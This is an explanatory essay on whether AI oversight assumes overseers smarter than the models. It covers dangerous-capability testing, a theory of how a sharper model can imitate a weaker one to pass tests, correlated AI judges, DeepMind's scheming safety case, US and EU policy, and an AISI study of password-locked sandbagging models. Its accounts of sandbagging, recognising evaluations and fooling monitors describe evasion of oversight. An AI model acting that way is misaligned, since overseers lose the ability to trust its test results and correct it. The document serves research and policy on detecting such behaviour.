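# Which AI governance mechanisms assume the overseer is more capable than the model

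## What does it mean for a rule to assume a smarter overseer?

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and company policies that try to keep AI safe and accountable. Much of it now concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on these models that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Britain relies on a government testing body, the AI Security Institute, and the companies add their own tests and commitments.

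Each of these arrangements needs an overseer, which may be a regulator, a government institute, an auditor, a company's test team, or an AI tool working for one of them. The overseer examines something and draws a conclusion from the result. Sometimes that conclusion follows only if the overseer is at least as capable as the model at the relevant task. The people who write the rules seldom state this assumption, because for most of the history of regulation they had no reason to. The capability gap is how much better a model is than its overseer at the task that matters for a check.

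### Five ways of checking

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's abilities or behaviour before release. The developer's staff usually run it, and a government institute or a hired specialist sometimes runs another.

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave, in order to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The attackers may be company employees, outside contractors or government experts.

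In an audit, an outside firm or certified body compares what a developer does and says with a standard, such as a law or the developer's own published policy. The auditor works from documents, interviews and whatever access to the model it can get.

Incident reporting requires a developer to tell an authority when something has gone seriously wrong. The developer checks first, since it has to notice the event and recognise what it was, and the authority then reviews the report.

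Know-your-customer rules, borrowed from banking, require suppliers of models or computing power to identify their customers and refuse or report suspicious ones. The supplier checks a person or a company, not a model.

### Four ways of falling short

An overseer can fail at any of these for lack of information. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six oversight arrangements, and its clearest example of this is COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS predicts barely better than untrained volunteers. Anyone with statistical training could assess it, but its maker treats the method as a trade secret. A law requiring disclosure would solve most of the problem.

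An overseer can also lack staff, access or legal power. By early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. Its reviewers can still assess most of them one by one, but the number of devices has grown while the agency has lost about 15% of its workforce. More money would help with the staff shortage. According to Rost, the British institute had no legal power in early 2026 to make a company hand over a model, change it or hold back its release. Parliament could grant that power by statute.

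An overseer with every document, a full staff and the authority to stop a release may still be unable to tell what the model can do, or whether the model's work is any good. That is a shortfall of capability, and the usual remedies do less to fix it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, suggests why. On the Institute's open-ended biology questions, people with relevant PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38%. The best models beat that baseline by up to 60%, which puts them at about 61%. With a larger budget, an overseer could hire more people with PhDs, but not people who know more biology than anyone on the job market.

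Disclosure has a similar limit. Rost distinguishes the capability problem from two older ideas from economics that resemble it. Information asymmetry means that one party knows something the other does not, and sharing the information helps because the other party could understand it once told. Bounded rationality means that people have too little time or attention to work everything out, and institutions help because everyone involved has roughly the same limits. An overseer with a capability shortfall can receive the full record and still be unable to process it. Disclosure and funding may therefore not solve the problem, but whether paying for laboratory trials, more time or AI assistants would do so is an open empirical question.

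### Haven't regulators always known less?

In some fields, people can assess results they could not have produced. Reviewers of a new medicine don't need to be able to invent the molecule, because they can compare how many patients recovered with the drug and how many without it. An aviation authority can require a manufacturer to show that a wing holds at one and a half times the greatest load it should meet in service, and someone who could never design a wing can see whether it holds. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that legislators know less about money than central bankers do, yet can see, with the help of staff economists, whether inflation hit its target.

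Regulators normally know less than the firms they regulate, and that alone is no reason for alarm. But a medicine or an aircraft wing behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Regulators have had a much harder time when the regulated party reacts to inspection. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised the laboratory emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted, and it went undetected for years, until researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road. Even in that case, human investigators were up against human engineers, and the software stayed the same while the investigators looked for it.

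A frontier model can itself recognise that it is probably being tested, work out what the tester wants to see, and act on that. Rost cites research in which models told evaluations apart from ordinary use with nearly 80% accuracy, and treats this as evidence that they adjust their behaviour accordingly, but recognising a test does not establish that a model exploits it. The UK AI Security Institute was more guarded. Its testers found that models could sometimes sandbag, meaning perform below their real ability, when instructed to, but as of late 2025 it had no evidence of models doing so spontaneously.

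Rost predicts from this that a protein-folding program may be easy to govern by disclosure even if it far exceeds any biologist at its one task, because it does not respond to its inspectors. A much less capable system that does respond would be harder to govern this way. If that is right, the worry should be about capable systems that can also shape what the overseer sees, rather than about raw ability alone.

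People who can't judge an expert's reasoning can still decide whether to trust the expert by asking what rival experts think and how past advice turned out. Rost argues that this breaks down for frontier models, which have no community of peers to cross-examine them and whose track record comes largely from tests they may learn to game. The point about track records is a good one, but the point about peers seems too strong. Several companies build frontier models, and one company's model can examine another's, though this raises the question of how far anyone should rely on the examining model.

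### The cognitive comparability thesis

Both of Rost's April 2026 papers rest on the claim that political theory presupposes "cognitive comparability", meaning that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal cognitive abilities. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if citizens can follow and accept the reasons for it. For Philip Pettit, people are free only if they can contest what the powerful do to them, which requires them to recognize when an interference is arbitrary. Joseph Raz allowed that people may obey an authority without understanding it, provided they can judge its record. Rost observes that people need a certain level of understanding to apply each requirement, and that none of these theories specifies what that level is.

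The most important consequence for oversight is that checks meant to back each other up weaken together when a system is far more capable than its overseers. A central bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to a committee that understands monetary policy, and the government can decline to reappoint its governor, so the other checks hold when one fails. With a far more capable system, the explanation, the questioning and the sanction all depend on the same ability to evaluate what the system did, so three safeguards could in practice amount to one.

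Rost's argument concerns an extreme case, a superintelligent system that holds governing authority over people. Applying it to a commercial model that people test needs separate support. Rost also answers the charge that the argument is circular because a being that is by definition beyond humans was bound to fail under a theory made for human equals. Rost replies that the same framework yields mixed results when applied to existing institutions, so not everything fails under it. That is fair, but it shows only that the framework can distinguish among human institutions.

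The companion paper applies the idea to real arrangements, with results that are suggestive at best. Rost rated each arrangement on six dimensions and counted how many were under strain or failing: three for sentencing tools, one for the FDA, three for the EU's AI Act, four for the British institute and six for the companies' voluntary commitments. The sixth case, nuclear inspection, served only as an analogy. Strain seems to rise with the capability of the systems, but the trend nearly disappears without the voluntary commitments. The arrangements for the most capable systems are also the youngest and legally the weakest, and Rost concedes that the sample cannot separate this explanation from capability. Rost also did all the rating alone.

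One finding still holds, because it rests more on reasoning than on the scores. Rules that require someone to follow and assess what a model did should become less effective as models improve, because they depend on comprehension. A regulator can order a system shut down without understanding how it works, so rules like this, which depend on authority, should not be affected.

Lawyers have reached a similar conclusion by studying existing rules. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study with funding from Microsoft, examined British and EU rules on online platforms, personal data, financial services and AI. It found that regulators have managed without precise standards of performance because "human competence is recognisable by other humans". Regulators also assume that a firm can give reasons for its decisions and explain its failures. Neither assumption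 holds reliably when an AI agent has made the decision, even if the agent is not superintelligent.

### Trust but verify

California's lawmakers started from a different problem, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called "information deficits". The report, written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, recommended a "trust but verify" approach and presented outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and public information-sharing largely as ways to correct these deficits. Much of this went into the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

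SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Each of these developers writes its own safety framework, decides when an ability becomes dangerous, assesses its own models against that threshold, and publishes a summary. It must state how far outside evaluators took part, but the act sets no minimum for their involvement. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company misleads the public, fails to report or breaks its own framework.

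Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, says that the companies "hold much of the relevant technical expertise" and that government bodies get the power to verify their claims. This division of labour is sensible if the state's problem is missing information, but it fits a capability problem less well. An official can confirm from records that a company ran the tests it promised, but needs to be about as good at testing as the company to confirm that those tests would have found a dangerous ability. If the model has become too capable for the company's own test team to assess, the company has the same shortfall as the officials checking its claims.

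California has since moved towards more verification. The state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), from September, refers to a new law for certifying independent verifiers with "sufficient technical expertise to objectively review" AI models. Expertise that is sufficient this year may not be enough for next year's models. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out recommendations, not yet law, that the state rather than the companies set baseline standards, that independent testing be mandatory at every stage, and that officials be able to order an emergency shutdown. These would give California the power and independent staff it has lacked. Carrying out a shutdown order takes little understanding, but somebody still has to recognise the emergency.

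### A test for the hidden assumption

A mechanism depends on the overseer's ability if the same result would no longer support the same conclusion when the model is more capable but access, staff and legal powers are unchanged.

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can carry out some dangerous task, then tests for the ability and finds nothing. If the test methods would miss the ability 5% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. If the model improves while the methods stay the same, so that they would miss the ability 50% of the time, the same clean result leaves a chance of about 11%. If they would miss it 90% of the time, the chance is about 18%, barely below the overseer's original estimate. The test result looks the same in all three cases. If the test had found the ability, however, that finding would hold no matter how capable the model was.

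The test also identifies failures that a smarter overseer would not have prevented. If a mechanism already fails with a weak model because the company withholds its records or the regulator has no power to act, the problem is information, staff or law.

An overseer needs different skills for different checks, but most of those skills fall under four tasks. One is drawing out a model's abilities, which specialists call elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best outside tools and prompting methods raised models' success on a standard set of software problems by almost 40% over a basic set-up. A tester without them would have reported that the models were much weaker. The Institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do.

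An overseer can also grade the output. Someone with an answer key can grade work above their own level, and sometimes an experiment can take the place of the key. The Institute used AI judges to score laboratory instructions that models had written, then checked a selection in a real laboratory. Without an answer key or an experiment, the grade depends on the grader's own judgement.

The overseer must also detect concealment, which includes sandbagging and misleading explanations. Asking the model is a poor substitute. Reed and colleagues note that a model's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached its answer. Finally, once a model is in use, someone has to recognise harm and trace it to its source. Much of the difficulty is that developers, the firms that adapt their models, and users each have only part of the information. But when a harm is too subtle for any of them to notice,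 the problem is insufficient capability.

A model does not overtake its overseers at all of these at once, or in every subject. In November 2026, Ziosi pointed to striking advances in mathematics and coding, and to models that had found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities. An overseer whose job is to find such flaws first is plainly behind. Results in biology were more mixed when the UK AI Security Institute last published its figures. Models were up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, but they struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish. Those weaknesses may well have changed in the year since. Because models' abilities are uneven, the test has to be applied to each task separately. The same examiner could be unable to judge a model's advice on a failed experiment but perfectly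 able to see that it had joined the pieces of a plasmid in the wrong order.

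## What can a test show about a system sharper than its tester?

Examiners can only mark differences they can see, so one who can't tell good laboratory advice from bad will give both the same mark. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) built a mathematical theory on this observation and used it to work out what a test can establish when the model may detect more than the tester.

Specialists already accepted that a failed test doesn't prove inability, usually because the testers may not have tried hard enough to draw the ability out. Mahran attributes part of the difficulty to the tester's own limits instead. Testers should work harder on the model if weak elicitation is the problem, but that effort is misdirected if the problem is their own limits.

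### Sorting inputs into classes

The theory starts with a set of inputs, such as prompts or whole situations. Two inputs belong to the same class if an agent, which may be a person, a model or a grading program, perceives them identically. The full set of classes is the agent's partition.

Mahran's one assumption about behaviour is that an agent's reply depends on an input only through the input's class. If P(s) is what the agent perceives on receiving input s, the reply is E(P(s)) for some rule E, so two inputs with the same P(s) get the same reply. The assumption also covers testers, because a tester's verdict is a kind of reply. A tester who can't tell two answers apart therefore has to give them the same mark.

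B's partition refines A's if B can tell apart every pair of inputs that A can, and perhaps others. B is then at least as sharp as A. Often neither partition refines the other, because each agent can tell apart some inputs that the other can't. Mahran expects this to be usual for agents that are built differently, and a human examiner and a language model surely are.

A test consists of inputs and, for each one, a set of acceptable replies. A tester can grade it correctly only if inputs that look alike to the tester have the same acceptable replies. An answer key helps because the tester then needs only to tell the questions apart and match each reply to the key.

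Mahran then defines the echo test, in which the tester sends an input and accepts any reply that looks the same to the tester. Nobody would license a model on this basis, but the test is a useful yardstick. Mahran proves that a pass on any other test the tester can grade reveals nothing more about what the examinee can tell apart, so the limits of the echo test apply to all of them.

### Four cards and a colour-blind tester

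Suppose the inputs are four cards: a red circle, a green circle, a red square and a green square. The tester can't tell red from green, so she sorts the cards into two classes, circles and squares. Four examinees take the echo test, and the table gives their replies.

| Card sent | Sees colour and shape, hides colour | Sees only shape | Sees neither | Sees only colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | Red circle | Red circle | Red circle | Red circle |
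| Green circle | Red circle | Red circle | Red circle | Green circle |
| Red square | Red square | Red square | Red circle (wrong) | Red circle (wrong) |
| Green square | Red square | Red square | Red circle (wrong) | Green circle (wrong) |
| Result | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The examinee that sees everything can work out which cards look alike to the tester. It picks one card to stand for each group of lookalikes and returns that card every time. Mahran calls this emulation from above. An examinee whose partition refines the tester's can pass any test the tester can grade, as long as every question has an acceptable reply. It does so by ignoring the distinctions the tester doesn't make and answering from what remains.

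An examinee pretending it can't see colour gives the same reply on every card as one that really can't, so even a tester with perfect eyesight couldn't use the replies to tell the two apart.

All four cards look the same to the examinee that sees neither colour nor shape, so it has to give the same reply to each. That reply can't always be right, because no card is both a circle and a square. This is detection from below: if the tester can tell two inputs apart, the examinee can't, and the tester sends both, the examinee fails at least once. Guessing at random helps only a little. If a random reply is a circle with probability p, it is a square with probability at most 1 − p, so the chance of being right on both cards is at most p(1 − p), which is never more than a quarter. If the tester sends each card five times, the chance of getting every reply right falls below one in a thousand.

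The two results point in opposite directions because an agent can always ignore a distinction it sees but can't use one it doesn't see. But the examinee in the last column fails even though it sees something the tester can't. Its failure reveals one gap and gives the tester no information about how well it sees colour.

### A floor and no ceiling

A pass on the echo test therefore shows that the examinee draws at least the distinctions the tester draws, but not how many more it draws. In Mahran's example, the inputs are worked solutions to mathematics problems, each with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. The judge reads only the final answer. A model that checks the reasoning can hide this by always returning a valid solution with the right number. It then passes on all twenty possible inputs, just as a model that ignores the reasoning would. A longer marking guide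 makes no difference if it still covers only the final answer.

A judge who can't make fine enough distinctions to test a system gets no warning of it. A pass from that judge looks the same as a pass from an adequate one, and the report that reaches a regulator would look the same too. Checking the judge would require a sharper judge, whose own adequacy nobody has checked either.

In Mahran's example, treating a suspicious failure as a sign that a model is hiding something gives the wrong result. An honest model that reads the reasoning but mistakes an 8 for a 3 fails the test, while the model that is hiding its ability passes. With enough questions, a detector based on failure would flag every honest but weaker model and miss every skilled concealer. Researchers can catch this error by including honest but weak models in their experiments. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes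 an exercise with a similar control, in which testers had to pick out deliberately underperforming models from a group that included harmless decoys.

Elicitation acts on the model, so it can turn a fail into a pass and reveal an ability to the tester. But harder questions and better tools for the model don't help the tester detect what the model is doing, so a pass still means what it meant before. If a model imitates a weaker one and elicitation doesn't break the imitation, Mahran predicts that putting more resources into the model won't make detection more likely, while putting more into the evaluator might.

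This is a prediction, not a finding, and much depends on its condition. Prompting and further training have both exposed abilities that researchers had deliberately trained models to hide, so testers would be wrong to give up on elicitation. Mahran replies that further training produces a different agent, which the proof doesn't cover. That is consistent, but a practical tester may not care whether the agent is new if the hidden ability comes out. A sharper evaluator can catch a disguise that was only good enough to fool the previous evaluator, but no tester who looks only at behaviour can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model.

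### More testers, or different ones

There may be no single evaluator sharp enough to test a frontier model. Mahran suggests combining evaluators with different blind spots, because a group can tell apart any two inputs that at least one member can tell apart. If the colour-blind tester is joined by a colleague who sees colour but not shape, together they can distinguish all four cards, which neither could do alone. An examinee that sees colour can now prove it if it is willing to. But if it keeps hiding the ability, it now fails on the green cards just as a colour-blind examinee would, so the pair still can't tell concealment from weakness.

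An extra evaluator adds nothing if it makes only distinctions that the group already makes, and this is a real worry with AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the group is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that comes to about 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for independent judges of the same quality.

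Choosing judges from different companies doesn't seem to make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges amounted to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

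These studies measured votes or shared errors, whereas Mahran's argument is about pooling what each judge can see. In a majority vote, one judge who spots a flaw loses to eight who miss it. On one of Kohli's datasets, the best single judge scored 84% and the panel scored 78%. A group that pooled its distinctions would have to take one member's objection seriously, so it would raise more false alarms, and someone would have to decide which objections were sound. Judges who make the same mistakes probably don't have many different distinctions to pool, but "two effective votes" still doesn't measure how sharp a well-organised group could be.

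Using AI judges to save money has a separate limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it judges can at best halve the number of answers that need checking against the truth. A test that needed 1,000 expert-checked answers would still need about 500.

### Where the proof stops

Mahran's results cover only a system's ability to tell things apart. A program that copies its input passes every echo test but has no other skill. Language models can copy their prompts, and on Mahran's account any system that can do this has the finest possible partition of its inputs, so detection from below hardly applies to it. The half of the theory that predicts failures therefore applies little to the systems it was written for.

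Competence requires a model to tell apart questions with different correct answers, because otherwise it must get at least one of them wrong. But a model that can tell them apart may still get them all wrong, so it could be sharper than its tester in this sense and quite harmless.

The model must also be able to find the disguise, and Mahran proves only that a suitable set of replies exists. To pass for a weaker model in a long biology exam, a model would need to know which questions the weaker model gets wrong, and how. It would also need to know how the tester perceives its answers. Mahran cites an experiment in which a monitor read models' written reasoning while they deliberately underperformed. The monitor approved 2–6% of the successful attempts when the models didn't know about it and 16–36% when they did. Even then, the monitor caught most of them. More capable models may well do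 better at this, so the protection is unlikely to be permanent.

The theory also assumes that an agent carries nothing over from one question to the next, so it doesn't cover agents that keep notes between tasks. Memory could help a model keep its answers consistent, or it could produce contradictions for a tester to find, and Mahran's proof doesn't show which.

Even the floor depends on the tester trying every input, which is impossible in practice, so a real pass covers only the distinctions the tester happened to try. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves limits on tests of models that behave differently in conditions the tests rarely sample. If a condition comes up once in a million prompts, a thousand random tests have about a 0.1% chance of including it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that good behaviour on a finite set of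 tests doesn't uniquely identify a model's underlying values if the model adapts to being tested. Neither result depends on Mahran's partitions, so the general conclusion would hold even if that framework described language models poorly.

Nobody can tell two systems apart by their behaviour if they behave identically. This is the most secure part of the theory, and it is close to obvious. Mahran also describes which systems can disguise themselves this way and which remedies can't remove the disguise.

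### Letting the world do the marking

Some tests don't depend on the tester's judgement. If a model writes a program, the tester can run it. If a model says it can open a lock, the tester can see whether the lock opens. A chess novice can see who won a game without understanding the moves. Tests like these let an overseer confirm abilities far above their own, because the result separates good work from bad. A formal proof has the same advantage if a simple program can check it line by line.

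Such tests offer much less protection against a model that deliberately underperforms. Success proves that the model can do the task, but the tester can't tell from a failure whether the model was unable to do it or didn't try.

An outcome check can also miss a lot, because it gives the same mark to everything that passes. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from the research organisation METR, reports a study in which four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. They also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that those projects had accepted. Some rejections were about style, but others were for code that didn't fix the problem or that broke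 something else. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had only one attempt each, so the study doesn't measure what current models can do.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a similar problem in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular set of 731 programming tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some automated tests rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones. OpenAI found many of these faults with the help of AI agents and noted that they have become easier to detect as models improve. Evaluators can therefore improve along with the models they evaluate, which is a reason not to read Mahran too pessimistically.

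A tester can also check whether a system's answers contradict each other, which requires neither judging the work nor watching the outcome. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for contradictions in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board that has no pawns and no castling leaves each side's chances unchanged, so the program's estimate shouldn't change either. In about 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, the two estimates differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. At least one of the two had to be badly wrong, and an amateur could see this without knowing which.

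Mahran defines a test as marking each reply separately, so the definition doesn't cover these checks, which compare replies with one another. The checks let a weak examiner find real errors in a much stronger system. Giving the program eight times as much search reduced the failures only three- to sevenfold. But the checks don't reveal hidden abilities, and a model that hid an ability consistently could pass them all.

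Much of the work that matters most for safety has no observable outcome. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) lists security review, monitoring other systems, and research on how to make AI safe as examples. A human reviewer or a weaker trusted model usually checks such work, because there is no independent record of the right answer. If a model reviewing code deliberately doesn't report a vulnerability, nothing visible happens until an attacker finds it.

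### Arguing that a model can't

Developers nevertheless use a model's failures on tests to argue that it is safe. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) concludes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached a critical level of ability to undermine human control, because it performed too poorly on two sets of challenges. One set measured stealth, and the other measured situational awareness, meaning whether the model understood its own circumstances well enough to act on them. In 50 trials, the model never solved 8 of the 11 situational awareness challenges.

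Google DeepMind based a safety case on results like these. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. DeepMind argued that a model would need both abilities to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months examining this argument for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found that nine of the eleven awareness challenges depended on whether the model noticed that it had to edit a configuration file, so the eleven challenges amounted to only about three different tests.

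They also objected, more fundamentally, that a model that understood its situation would have both the means and a motive to fail a test of that understanding. The safety case therefore "assumes the very capability absence it is trying to demonstrate". Mahran reaches the same conclusion in general terms. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because it is behaving as if it does, so anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model can't do something has to assume that the model cooperated.

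Mahran calls an examinee cooperative if it passes whenever it is able to, so it also has to know what the tester will accept. An honest model that misunderstands the task isn't cooperative in this sense. Asking the model whether it did its best adds nothing, because no test of behaviour can refute a model that falsely denies seeing a difference, although a tester can expose one that falsely claims to see it.

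The assumption may still be reasonable for a particular model. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous sandbagging by late 2025, and DeepMind listed sandbagging among the weaknesses of its case. Barrett and colleagues judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model didn't reliably complete the challenges, but weak evidence that it lacked the underlying abilities. DeepMind would have needed evidence from outside the failed tests to strengthen the second claim. The reviewers pointed out that it had neither examined the model's internal workings nor tried elicitation methods for bringing out hidden abilities.

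## What does it prove when a model fails a dangerous-capability test?

DeepMind used one model's failure on dangerous-capability tests to argue that the model was safe. Governments are starting to rely on the same reasoning more generally. They infer that if testers couldn't get a model to do something dangerous, it can't do it, and the developer may therefore release it. Testers run these evaluations before deployment to check for capabilities such as breaking into computers, helping to make biological or chemical weapons, or escaping human control.

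*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Testers list the ways a model could cause harm, write proxy tasks that are safer or simpler than the harmful acts, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer withholds it or deals with the risk before releasing it. If the model fails, the developer treats the danger as absent, although nobody has tested the harmful act itself.

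### Whom do the testers have to outdo?

Failing a proxy task is reassuring only if the model would need the tested skill to do the dangerous thing. Suppose testers ask a model to exploit a flaw in a web browser, as a stand-in for breaking into a company's network. A model that fails might still get in by talking an employee into revealing a password. To rule out such alternatives, the testers have to think of every route the model or its user might take.

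How skilled the testers need to be depends on the threat. If the worry is a criminal using the model, testers need to understand the possible routes to harm about as well as criminals do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers can also gain an advantage by taking a version with no safety training and training it further, while the public gets only monitored access. If the model fails even then, it will probably fail for a criminal with fewer tools. Because this argument compares testers with criminals, it can hold even when the model is considerably more capable than the testers.

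If the worry is that the model will cause harm on its own, testers have no human attacker to compare it with. They have to get close to the limit of what the model can do and anticipate routes that people wouldn't think of. Barnett and Thiergart saw no way in 2024 to justify assuming that testers can do this. A failed test can therefore support a decent argument about misuse but only a poor one about a model acting alone.

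In either case, the testers must be able to grade the attempts and notice if the model isn't trying.

Critics in 2024 often warned that a test sets only a lower bound on a model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart wanted developers to publish and justify every assumption behind their tests, and to stop development if they couldn't. Testers have since worked on some of these assumptions by training models on sample answers before scoring them, reading the records of each attempt, and using AI monitors to search those records for cheating. The warning is still correct, but how far the measured score is likely to fall below the model's real ability now matters more.

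A model's failure on a test can also become outdated, because someone may find better tools or prompts for the same model after its release. Developers also use today's tests to plan for future models, by looking for precursor abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart noted that this works only if the gap between the two is large enough for developers to stop in time, and that nobody could predict its size.

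### What a failed test decides

In the United States, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave these tests an official role but little legal force. It told agencies to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

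A model that scores below the threshold isn't a covered model, so the early-access period doesn't apply to it. If the score was low because of weak elicitation or sandbagging, the government misses the closer look that might have revealed the mistake. Because the benchmark covers only hacking, a model with dangerous biological skills could still score below the threshold. The test's secrecy makes it harder for developers to train their models for it, but also prevents most outside scientists from checking whether the tasks are hard enough.

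The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or when companies would start using the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

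A small unit of the Commerce Department is responsible for civilian testing. It was formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now, according to the title of its NIST page, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House had also asked the unit's officials to report informally to one of the president's offices, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Money, a permanent leader and legal independence would help with these problems, none of which depends on how capable the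 models are.

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties and significant penalties, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues contrast with the lighter American approach in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which calls for elicitation methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model or being deceived by it. The drafters saw the problem of sandbagging, but they responded with a standard of effort, so a developer could meet it by using the best available methods and still miss a hidden ability.

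Several American bills would give test results more weight. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before they are used, even internally. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards.

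MONITOR and FRONTIER would both leave the testing to independent verification organisations. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the July version of FRONTIER would have a new under secretary license these organisations, with licensing rules due within 180 days. But the power to block a release is of little use if the test gives the regulator no reason to block it.

An earlier proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make testing by the Department of Energy mandatory for developers whose systems exceed a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This is better in one respect, because a model couldn't avoid the test by doing badly on an earlier one.

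### Catching a model that holds back

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an experiment, run with the research group FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic, on whether testers can detect sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team of three or four people prepared five models. It trained two to underperform unless the input contained a password, so that using the password could confirm the ability was still there. The other three were harmless. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

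The red team made both sandbaggers from the same open model, Llama 3.3 70B, by training it to imitate a much smaller model. Cedar held back on many kinds of task, while Oak held back only on hacking challenges. Oak's password was a two-space indent, instead of the usual four, in the description of its tools. When the indent was there, Oak showed its full ability. The red team also gave some models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to make harmless models look suspicious.

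Cedar imitated the small model convincingly. One question listed various objects, including eleven musical instruments, and asked how many instruments there were. With the password, Cedar answered eleven. Without it, Cedar picked out the right items but answered eight, which a reader would probably take for an ordinary mistake. The small model itself answered six.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers, to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It judged only one of the five models correctly, which is worse than random guessing would do on average. It caught Oak, but it also flagged all three harmless models and wrongly concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

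In the second phase, the blue team got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. It now caught Cedar and cleared one of the harmless models, but it lost confidence in its correct verdict on Oak, so it finished with two correct verdicts out of five.

In its summary of the study, AISI counts ten detection methods. The researchers tried some of them only after the game, when they knew the answers.

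| Method | What the testers do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Look for suspicious answers, by eye or with AI tools | Missed Cedar and raised false alarms |
| Prompting | Ask in ways meant to bring out ability or a confession | Unreliable, though it helped to expose Oak |
| User personas | Have the model write the user's part of the conversation | No promise (after the game) |
| Deception probes | Look for signs of deception in internal activity | Better than transcripts, but odd habits set them off |
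| Sandbagging probes | Look for signs of underperformance in internal activity | Some promise (after the game) |
| Fuzzing | Add noise to internal activity | Some promise (after the game) |
| Sparse autoencoders | Break internal activity into more readable parts | Some promise (after the game) |
| Training on the same test | Show the model a correct answer, then test it again | Restored both sandbaggers, but also raised some harmless models' scores |
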